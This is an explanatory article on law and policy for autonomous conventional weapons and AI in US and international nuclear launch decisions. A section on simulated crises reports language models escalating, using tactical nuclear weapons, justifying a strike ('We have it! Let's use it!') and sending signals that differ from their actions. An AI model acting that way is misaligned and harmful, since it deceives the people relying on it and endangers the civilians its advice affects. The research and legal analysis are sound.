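# Law and policy on AI-initiated nuclear and conventional strikes

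## What an autonomous strike is and what kinds of rule apply to it

An autonomous strike is an attack in which a machine, once a person has activated it, selects a target and uses force against it without anyone approving that particular attack. Warships have carried guns that can do this since 1980, and since about the early 1990s Israel has had a drone that can find and attack radars on its own. Newer software can also pick out vehicles and people, and it does a growing share of the work before a weapon fires.

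No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. The limits on them come from the general law of war, national legislation, the internal orders of defense ministries, public promises by governments and, more recently, contracts with technology companies. The same kinds of rule apply to nuclear weapons, but the debate there is mostly about whether software may have any part in the decision to launch.

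### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into many stages, but five are enough to compare weapons. A person or machine detects an object, identifies it as a target, decides to attack it, releases the weapon and, where time allows, can abort the attack.

| | Detect | Identify | Decide | Release | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Crew, through the drone's sensors | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
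| Phalanx ship's gun, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Operator on watch |
| Harpy radar-hunting munition | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Nobody (fire and forget) |
| Software that recommends targets | Machine | Machine proposes, person checks | Person | Person, using a separate weapon | Person |

The word "drone" causes much of the confusion about autonomous strikes. The Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026 that the human operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force. Software may keep such a drone level and its camera steady, but the crew on the ground judges what the picture shows and fires.

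Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun, a ship's last defense against missiles that have got past its other weapons. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and check the result, by itself. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that the gun's control system checks only whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The object's speed must fall within a range that the crew can adjust. A friendly aircraft on the wrong course could in principle meet the same criteria, and SIPRI found that electronic friend-or-foe checks are uncommon on close-in guns. Crews of air defense systems generally reduce the danger by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft.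 They can also choose a mode in which a person must approve each launch. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX, operators of the current Phalanx have control stations where they can see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

Harpy, an offensive weapon that is part drone and part missile, is a loitering munition, meaning that it circles over an area until a target appears. It waits for the emissions of an air defense radar and dives onto the source. Its manufacturer, IAI (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and fire-and-forget, and advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. It can stay up for as long as nine hours, according to a press account reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in the Red Cross's legal casebook. The endurance matters because crews often switch off their radars to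 hide. Whoever launches a Harpy therefore chooses an area and a kind of target, but may not know which radar it will hit, or when. Fire-and-forget is a design choice, and IAI's later Mini Harpy instead gives the operator control up to the last moment and the power to stop an attack at any stage, Janes reported.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action but does not release weapons. Such software was already common by 2017, when SIPRI counted 154 military systems with some automated targeting. In 50 of them, the software assisted a human operator, who decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. For the rest, either the system carried no weapon or public sources did not make clear whether it could fire by itself.

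### How the definitions work

The most widely quoted definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even when a sailor is monitoring it.

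A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the weapon in. Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, Operation Spiderweb, seems to fit this category. According to Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link and detonate on impact.

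The classification depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a type of target, such as every tank of a given model, does not. The directive also classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, including ones that find their target only after launch, if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will detect only what an operator has selected. The same missile can therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a crew uses it. A Harpy launched at an area where a radar might be would seem to fail the condition, since "enemy radars" is a class of target, and Just Security also describes the weapon as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's test.

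The test's boundaries are unclear. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt the tanks down one by one are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

The 2023 change in wording from "human operator" to "operator" did not matter, because the glossary defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

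In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those triggered by their surroundings when sensor data match a "target profile", a generalized approximation of a type of target. The user does not choose or know the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. Read broadly, this description includes landmines. The Pentagon's directive expressly excludes both landmines and cyber capabilities.

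The directive also excludes decision-support systems that are not weapon systems. This exclusion is easy to apply to an analyst's laptop but much harder to apply to a network in which one program finds the target, another assigns a drone and a third guides the drone to the target. According to Just Security, more autonomy is likely to be found in such networks and less in individual weapons.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

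Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, which Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts with no human input. The first label roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the second its operator-supervised one. But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stressed that the Pentagon's policy never required a "human in the loop" or even used the phrase, and the policy's 2023 text does not use it either.

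The labels describe a way of using a weapon, but people tend to apply them to the weapon itself. Phalanx moves from one category to another when the crew changes its mode. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, which would put a human in the loop.

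The labels also don't show how much time a person has to decide or what that person knows. Britain's Rapier air defense system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to SIPRI. Crews use automatic modes when an attack is too fast for people to respond, so a supervisor may have little chance to override the system. A person in the loop may approve a target after seeing only the information the software displays. "Out of the loop" wrongly suggests that no human decided anything, even though someone chose to launch the weapon and where to launch it. People who call for "meaningful human control", a term no treaty defines, are trying to describe what the loop labels miss.

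### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has already attacked people rests on two sentences in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council. The report describes an offensive that began in late March 2020, in which forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, pushed back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that remotely flown combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can use machine learning to recognize targets, including people.

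The Panel found that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, but it did not find that one had killed anybody or had selected its own target in any particular attack. The "or" in the Panel's account leaves open which weapon struck whom, and howitzers and rocket launchers were firing in the same offensive. The Panel used the phrase "significant casualties" for Pantsir air defense systems, though some press reports quoted it as if it described Haftar's men. The manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes and disputes that it worked autonomously in Libya.

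Outside experts disagreed about what the report showed. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted only that the drone could operate autonomously. Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 choosing its own target looks exactly like one under manual control, which matters for any rule on autonomous strikes. The same difficulty arises in later cases, such as the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025.

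### Six kinds of rule

A treaty binds the states that have consented to it. The parties can amend it, and most treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. A state that breaks a treaty must stop the violation and repair the harm. Other states may respond with sanctions, or with a lawsuit if an international court has jurisdiction, and individuals can be prosecuted for war crimes. New treaty rules are hard to adopt when every party has a veto. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what many others want, as A News observed after the November 2026 conference.

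Customary international law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. It binds all states except the rare one that persistently objected while a rule was forming, and its rules on fighting also bind armed groups. No body can repeal it, and it changes only as states change their practice and their views of what the law requires. Breaching it has much the same consequences as breaching a treaty. Autonomous weapons are therefore subject to law even without a treaty of their own. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center on the law of war, argued that custom already forbids weapons that cannot tell fighters from civilians, whether or not a human supervises them.

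Statutes and executive directives apply within one country. In the United States, Congress makes and repeals statutes, subject to the president's veto, and they bind everyone their text covers, including the military. Violating a statute can lead to prosecution, a lawsuit or a loss of funds, although American courts often decline to rule on disputes over the use of military force. A directive binds only the department that issues it. A deputy secretary of defense approved the current Directive 3000.09, and the holder of that office can waive its senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The first version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was set to lapse in 2022 unless officials renewed it. People who ignore a directive risk internal discipline or a refused approval, but outsiders can rarely enforce it in court.

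In September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. A directive may not be enough to give it all the powers he wants. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create the command under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers may need an act of Congress.

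In a political declaration, governments announce how they intend to behave without accepting a legal duty. Most promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches are political declarations. A government can withdraw from one, but it will face criticism and lose trust. If states keep such a promise for long enough, it may help a customary rule to form.

A contract binds only the buyer and the supplier, so it does not restrict a rival's software, and the two parties can rewrite it by agreement. Breach leads to damages, termination or a cut in service. Contracts became an issue in this debate in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

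Several of these rules can apply to the same strike, and a strike that complies with one may still violate another. A directive cannot authorize what a statute forbids, and neither excuses a state from its obligations under international law.

International law has two separate bodies of rules on force. The law on resort to force, found chiefly in the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use force against another, and generally allows it only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, and binds attacker and defender equally.

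## US law on AI and the nuclear launch decision

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has to agree. Congress has enacted one provision on the role AI may play, a 2024 statement of policy, and several bills introduced in 2026 would add an outright prohibition. A launch involves steps by different people, some of them completed before the President hears of an attack, so whether each text would stop a use of AI depends on which step the AI takes over.

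### From warning to launch

A missile fired from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. The exact launch procedures are secret, and the times below are estimates based largely on the work of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades.

| Step | Who acts | Rough time | Where AI could enter |
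|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars later pick up the missiles | First minutes of flight | Telling missiles from other heat sources, combining sensor data |
| Assessment | Duty officers judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are | About 3 minutes | Estimating confidence, filtering out false alarms |
| Conference | Commanders brief the President on the attack and the options | About 6 minutes, sometimes less | Summarizing, ranking options, predicting an enemy's response |
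| Order | The President proves his identity with a code, and a command center sends a short encrypted message | 1 to 2 minutes | Drafting, routing and checking the message |
| Crew action | Crews compare the message with codes in their safes and launch | About a minute for silo missiles, about 15 for submarines | Replacing the crew |

Nobody can recall a missile after launch. As a safeguard at the last step, two officers in each underground control center must act together, and a launch normally needs the "votes" of two such centers. The officers check that the order is authentic, but they have no means of checking whether the attack that prompted it is real.

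Each of these steps has used ordinary software for decades. The newer AI proposals mostly concern the first three. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, which controls nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would help leaders by sorting data faster but must never make the decision for them. AI could still have considerable influence on the decision under that rule, because a President with six minutes to decide will rely largely on the warning and the briefing.

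### What people contributed during false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without the President. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

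A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the next serious alarm, on June 3, 1980. Displays showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The officers on duty noticed that the figures made no sense and that the sensors showed no missiles. The fault came back three days later. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, found that officers had to evaluate 147 alarms as possible attacks in 18 months.

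The Soviet case is better known. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new satellite system alerted Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. The system displayed a high reliability rating. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alerts.

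These episodes support the case for human judgment to different degrees. In 1979 and 1980 the officers compared a display with independent sensors, which a well-designed program could also do, and probably faster. Petrov relied on an idea about how wars begin that did not come from his instruments. He later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He was also one officer in a chain of command, so it is unclear whether a different report would have led to a Soviet launch.

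Every nuclear warning so far has been false, so doubt has always been right. The record therefore cannot show how often people would wrongly dismiss a real attack. This makes the argument for keeping people in the assessment narrower, but it is still strong because warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and a person can bring in knowledge from outside the system.

### The "human in the loop" commitment

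The clearest US promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy. The United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" at every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to the warning, the assessment and the briefing, as well as the order and the turning of the launch keys.

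The commitment binds only the executive branch, and a later administration can drop or rewrite it without asking Congress. It also leaves "in the loop" undefined. The term covers an officer who studies the raw radar data, and arguably also one who reads a program's conclusion aloud to the President.

Later policy keeps the core of the 2022 commitment but may not keep all of it. An official told Politico in September 2025 that the Trump administration supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons. That statement is shorter and doesn't make clear whether a person must also be involved in each critical step that informs the President. The provision Congress enacted between the two is also narrower than the 2022 commitment.

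### Section 1638

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is part of the yearly defense policy law for fiscal 2025, which took effect in December 2024. It opens with a "sense of Congress," a formal expression of opinion. Congress sees opportunities for AI to make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, improve planning, and model how weapons in the stockpile will work. It adds that "particular care" is necessary so that these tools do not put the country's most critical strategic assets at risk.

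The second half is a statement of policy. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," and the text names three ways in which it might do so:

- through "the functionality of weapons systems"
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- through "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

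The third item is the closest enacted US law comes to requiring a human in a launch. It most naturally describes the last steps, when people send the order and turn the keys. The text presupposes that the President decides, and it contains no equivalent of the word "informing" in the 2022 wording.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while leaving final authorization to people. The text supports that reading, but not the group's claim that the measure is "ensuring" human control. Its operative verb is "should," and it contains no prohibition, penalty or reporting duty. It also does not define AI or a positive human action. A Pentagon official who ignored the provision would depart from national policy but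 would not commit an offense or spend money unlawfully.

A statement of policy still has some use because the President cannot repeal it alone, Pentagon lawyers can cite it when they review a program, and members of Congress can hold officials to it at hearings. Encode's vice president Sunny Gandhi said there had previously been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

### The 2023 bill and the power of the purse

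An earlier proposal would have gone further. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sponsored the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Some online summaries wrongly describe it as law. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) legislation tracker page, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), lists only one action on the Senate bill, its introduction on May 1, 2023. The House version had 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's page on that bill. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

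The bill would have barred any federal spending to use an autonomous weapon system "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. It gave an unusually concrete definition of that control, as human control of both the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use.

Unlike a statement of policy, a spending ban legally restricts how officials use federal money. Under the Constitution, they may spend only what Congress has appropriated. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully exceed that limit, punishable by up to two years in prison, and agencies must report violations to the President and Congress. The threat of prosecution would matter little on the day of a nuclear war, so the ban would have most of its effect in peacetime, when budget officers and contract lawyers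 would have to consider whether they could lawfully pay for a system.

However, the bill covered money spent "to use" such a system and did not mention research, development or testing. The Pentagon could have argued that it was free to build an automatic launcher as long as it never switched it on.

### Three prohibitions proposed in 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. It would forbid the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's limits on conventional autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear clause. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of the bill from Slotkin's office, states the aim of keeping the decision to launch "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines." The bill's text doesn't quite match that aim, because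 it regulates only the execution of a launch and not the decision that precedes it.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has the same clause on execution and adds a ban on using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon." Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) describes the two together as a ban on using AI "to Target or Launch" nuclear weapons. The targeting ban would also apply in peacetime, because planners choose most nuclear targets years in advance. But the bill also states that AI may support analysis, prioritization and recommendations, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a program that ranks a thousand possible targets for a planner who accepts the top hundred.

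Elsewhere, the bill lists AI for nuclear target selection and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that the Pentagon may deploy only after a senior official has approved them in writing. Read alone, that provision suggests that such uses could be approved. The flat prohibition presumably prevails, but a careful drafter would remove the conflict before the bill became law.

The third text has advanced furthest. In June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would bar the Secretary of Defense from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon." The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026),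 the committee's clause covers a decision to initiate "the launch or detonation" but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, does not cover nuclear targeting. Congress had not finalized the NDAA by late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to include limits on military AI in it.

The Coons–Reed ban applies "except as may be provided in another statute," so a later Congress could authorize an exception without amending the ban. It covers "autonomy" as well as artificial intelligence, while the nuclear clauses of the other two bills cover only artificial intelligence. Those clauses might not cover a simple automatic system, such as one that fires when seismic sensors register explosions and the radio links to the capital go dead. A court might still include such a system, because both bills use a broad definition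 of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Coons–Reed wording largely avoids this question. Gillibrand's bill has a backup in a separate clause, which forbids the Pentagon to develop, buy or use autonomous weapon systems, with or without AI. None of that clause's narrow exceptions fits a nuclear launcher.

### A human decision on a machine's warning

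Suppose that no missiles have been launched at the United States, but a program that combines satellite and radar data reports with high confidence that 200 are heading for American silos. The duty officers have no time to examine the underlying data and pass the report on. The President has six minutes to decide and orders a launch. The crews authenticate the order and turn their keys.

None of the proposed nuclear prohibitions would clearly have stopped this. The software did not execute anything, so Slotkin's clause doesn't apply. It did not choose the American targets either, so Gillibrand's ban doesn't cover it. The 2023 bill would not clearly apply because people controlled the targets and the timing, and the warning program was not a weapon.

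The Senate committee's clause is harder to apply, because "use AI for the decision" could mean that the Pentagon lets AI make the decision or that it uses AI as an aid in making it. Under the second reading, the clause would prohibit the warning program. But the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office says the clause "prohibits AI from making the decision," which matches the first reading. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) likewise describes the draft as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to launch.

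The table compares this case with three others. Each cell gives the most natural reading of the text, and no court has interpreted any of these texts.

| Text | AI warns, President decides | AI selects nuclear targets | AI carries out the President's order | Machine launches with no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture commitment | Allowed with a human in the loop | Allowed with a human in the loop | Allowed with a human in the loop | Against policy |
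| Section 1638 (enacted) | Allowed | Not addressed | Against policy if no human acts | Against policy |
| 2023 bill (lapsed) | Allowed | No funds for an autonomous weapon without human control | No funds for an autonomous weapon without human control | No funds |
| Slotkin bill | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned if the machine counts as AI |
| Gillibrand bill | Allowed, perhaps after senior approval | Banned | Banned | Banned if the machine counts as AI or as an autonomous weapon |
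| Senate committee text | Allowed on the sponsors' reading | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |

Slotkin's bill and the committee's text each leave a gap that the other covers. Slotkin's bill would bar AI from carrying out an order that a President had properly given, while the committee's text would probably permit this because the decision would already have been made. Taken literally, Slotkin's language might also affect software that routes the launch message or monitors a missile before it leaves the silo. Congress could close both gaps by naming both the decision and its execution.

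Only Gillibrand's bill could plausibly regulate the warning software itself. Its definition of high-consequence uses mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications," although the Secretary would apparently have to designate warning software as a separate category. If that happened, the Pentagon would have to test the software under realistic conditions, record how it can fail and keep logs. An accountable person would need enough information to understand the basis for its main outputs, as far as technically feasible. The Coons–Reed bill also requires reviews of AI before deployment, but it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," which may well include warning software.

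A rule aimed at false warnings would have to govern how evidence is processed and shown to officers. The United States already seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radars, before it treats a warning as reliable. Congress could require that no single AI system process data from both, or that officers see each sensor's data before a program combines them. Either requirement would preserve the separate sensor data that officers used during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

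### Language models in simulated crises

AI can shape the President's choice through advice as well as warning. Researchers have run experiments on advice, but only with language models playing games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model controlled eight imaginary countries as they interacted over 14 simulated days. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three settings: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five showed some escalation, often through arms races, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict.

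Nuclear strikes were rare. The model most prone to them was a base version of GPT-4, which had not gone through the usual safety training. One of its justifications was "We have it! Let's use it!" That result is weak evidence about the models that companies sell to governments. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it established the method and showed that training could greatly change a model's behavior.

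*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), added the human comparison missing from that design. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The human and simulated teams agreed on many choices, but the simulated teams could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

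Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Under the rules, accidents could make an action more severe than the one the model chose.

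At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave way, even when it was losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

The effect of deadlines is the finding most relevant to a launch decision. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all. In games with a known final turn, it won three-quarters of the time, sometimes by escalating sharply near the end. A model that appears cautious in a test without a deadline may therefore behave quite differently under the time pressure of a real warning.

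These numbers are not forecasts. Payne ran only 21 games, with no real victims, and a game that rewards winning may push any player to escalate. He also did not run the same games with human leaders for comparison. The models played heads of state, a role that no government proposes to give them. Their realistic use is to advise leaders by drafting and ranking options. Newer models have since replaced all three. The experiments do support testing an advisory system under realistic deadlines before any commander relies on it. None of the nuclear prohibitions would require such testing, since the President would still make the decision.

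### The case for an automatic response

Some strategists think that strict human control could itself be dangerous. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less and less time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. An enemy might be tempted to strike first if it believed it could destroy the President and the command network before anyone replied. Lowther and McGiffin proposed considering an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct forces according to responses the President had chosen in advance. The enemy would then have less reason to strike first, since it would know that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation. Russia's Perimeter system, a Cold War backup for retaliation, rests on similar logic.

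The usual reply is that the United States could retaliate with submarines hours or days after losing its silos. Submarines carry more than half of the deployed US warheads, and the ones at sea are very hard to find. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review likewise stated that the country does not rely on launching under attack for a credible response. If retaliation can wait, a faster machine adds little, while a false alarm could start the war that the system exists to prevent.

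Submarines don't fully answer Lowther and McGiffin's concern, which is partly about command, because a crew that never receives an order cannot retaliate. The older remedies rely on people. They include a line of succession to the presidency, airborne command posts that can relay orders, and authority given to commanders in advance. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower delegated some nuclear authority to senior officers for cases in which they could not reach him. Delegation carries a risk of unauthorized use, but an officer can still wait for confirmation from a second sensor or ask whether an attack makes sense.

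A machine in that position would also have to recognize a nuclear first strike, which has never happened, so engineers could train it only on simulated attacks and decades of missile tests. An enemy or a third party could try to feed it false signals. The case for automation is therefore stronger for communications that can survive an attack, and for software that helps officers rule out false alarms, than for a machine that launches weapons. Current US policy already permits the first two uses.

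## International promises on human control of nuclear weapons

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have publicly accepted that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. None has taken on a legal duty to ensure this. Their promises are political declarations, and some cover many more of the steps from warning to launch than others.

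### The three-power statement of 2022

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognizes these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. The paper's wording is close to that of the US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year. In both documents, the word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and briefings that inform a decision.

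The promise has outlasted the Biden administration. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on October 31 on behalf of all three countries, repeats the wording and calls it a long-standing commitment. The joint text indicates that the Trump administration still accepts the "informing" half, which a US official's shorter statement to Politico a month earlier had left unclear.

The three governments did not define "control" or "involvement," and each decides for itself which actions are "critical." They also did not set up any reporting or inspections, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new warning program complies.

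### Lima and Shenzhen

In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that Washington would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China agreed to a narrower one six months later. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). They signed no agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

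It was the first time two nuclear rivals had made such a promise together. But the Lima wording has no equivalent of "informing" or "executing." Read literally, it would let either country use software to assess an attack and transmit the launch order, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of it to CNBC on November 20, after returning from the talks. He said that AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved."

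Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," which is broader and even less specific. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

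Unlike the Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding covers conventional operations. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks, though a nuclear launch would presumably count as a major military action. His wording is also weaker, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. For nuclear weapons, the Lima statement is still more precise and better documented.

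### The General Assembly's 2025 resolution

On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command and control. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
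- It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons," and to tell other states voluntarily how they put this into practice.
- It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums and at meetings of treaty parties.
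- It puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

The resolution is a non-binding recommendation, despite the word "demands." The second paragraph may also be addressed to fewer states than the first, because in UN documents "nuclear-weapon states" often means only the five that the NPT recognizes.

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Argentina and Burundi were among the opponents. The final vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

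Mexico had tried to make the resolution easy to accept. Its delegate stressed that it created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt voted in favor but complained that the draft had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to support it anyway (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

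### Why the nuclear-armed states did not support it

In their joint statement, the United States, Britain and France gave one reason for voting against the resolution, that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This is a fair description, since the preamble mentions benefits for verifying disarmament and for reducing risk in support of disarmament, but not that software might help officers recognize a false alarm. Australia and Switzerland made similar criticisms and still voted yes, while Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The omission therefore explains a lack of enthusiasm better than a vote against.

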